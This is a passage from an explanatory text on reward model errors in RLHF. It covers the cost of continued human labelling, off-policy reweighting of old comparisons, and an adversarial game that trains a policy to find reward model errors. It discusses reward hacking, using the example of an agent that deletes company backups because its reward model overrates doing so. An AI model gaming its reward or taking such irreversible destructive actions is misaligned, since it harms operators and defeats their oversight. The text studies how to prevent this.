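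The number of labels needed depends on how rare a fault the developer wants to catch. Labelling 300 random examples gives a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts. Repeating this for each of 100 reward model updates would take 30,000 labels. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 attempts, the same 100 updates would take about 30 million.

Experiments give only a rough idea of how much human feedback is needed in practice. The Atari agents needed several thousand comparisons, but they were weak by current standards. Ono and colleagues varied the number of machine-labelled pairs from 116,000 to 2.3 million, all from the starting policy. More pairs helped at first, but beyond about a million the reward model overfitted and the trained policies got worse. So even many judgements of the starting policy's behaviour did not replace judgements of how the policy behaved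 as it changed.

Continued feedback restricts useful behaviour less than the other methods, because people can approve a good new idea. But, as in the argument about planning agents, a label that arrives after an irreversible act is too late to prevent it, so people would have to judge the plan before the agent carries it out.

### Reusing the old labels

New human judgements are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to update the reward model without them. They retrain it on the original comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the answers and π_i the current one, a pair's weight is

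$$\frac{\pi_i(y_c|x)\,\pi_i(y_r|x)}{\pi_1(y_c|x)\,\pi_1(y_r|x)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely to give the chosen answer and twice as likely to give the rejected one, the pair counts six times. This weighting helps when the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. In the earlier example, a straight line fitted to answers of 50 to 200 words rose by 0.69 for each extra hundred words. The line would rise by 0.56 if it were fitted only to answers of 150 to 200 words, which is closer to the true slope of 0.5 at 200 words. But no weighting of these answers could show that the true reward starts to fall at 400 words.

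The researchers alternated between retraining the reward model and training the policy. After each round, they measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. A larger reward model again supplied the true rewards. On summaries, a policy with 1 billion parameters won 73.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 79.8% and 64.9%. In dialogue, the gains were only about 3 points.

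The reweighting may account for little of this. Full weights vary so widely that they make the fit unreliable, so in the language experiments the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become a million times as likely then counted only about 1.4% more. In a separate test with one run per method, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without retraining the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

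Ackermann and colleagues' method requires the probability that the original policy gave each answer, so it cannot use comparisons from unknown sources. The method allows new behaviour, but letting the KL reference move also loosens the restraint on the policy. It cannot prevent an irreversible mistake of a kind missing from the old comparisons.

### A contest between the model and the policy that exploits it

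Continued feedback waits for the policy to find an error by accident. A developer could instead train a second policy to look for errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, formulate this as a game. They developed it for learned simulators, in which an agent practises before it acts in the real world, and they present reward hacking in RLHF as another application. For a reward model, the objective would be

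$$\min_{\hat R}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big|.$$

One player picks the policy whose score is furthest from its true reward, and the other adjusts the reward model to shrink that gap. If the largest remaining gap is δ, a policy that maximises the score has a true reward at most 2δ below that of the best policy, by the same derivation as for a reward model that is accurate everywhere.

Dann and colleagues prove that finding the worst policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is the model's error at each step. In the example of the agent that frees up space on a company's servers, the adversary would soon delete the backups, because the first reward model overrates doing so by 101.5. People would label the result, the developer would retrain the reward model, and the adversary would search again. Dann and colleagues also prove that, for simulators, their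 version of this procedure converges instead of cycling. On simulated control tasks, it reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for choosing actions.

Applying this to human judgements is harder because nobody can calculate the adversary's reward until a person has judged the behaviour. The objective also counts underestimates as heavily as overestimates, so people may spend time correcting low scores for policies that no one would choose. However, the contest does not rule out any useful behaviour for the final policy.

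The adversary could also help with irreversible mistakes, because it can work in a simulator or with written plans. For example, a person can reject a written plan to delete the backups before anything is deleted. This works only if the person recognises the harm from the description and the adversary finds the plan before the deployed agent does.
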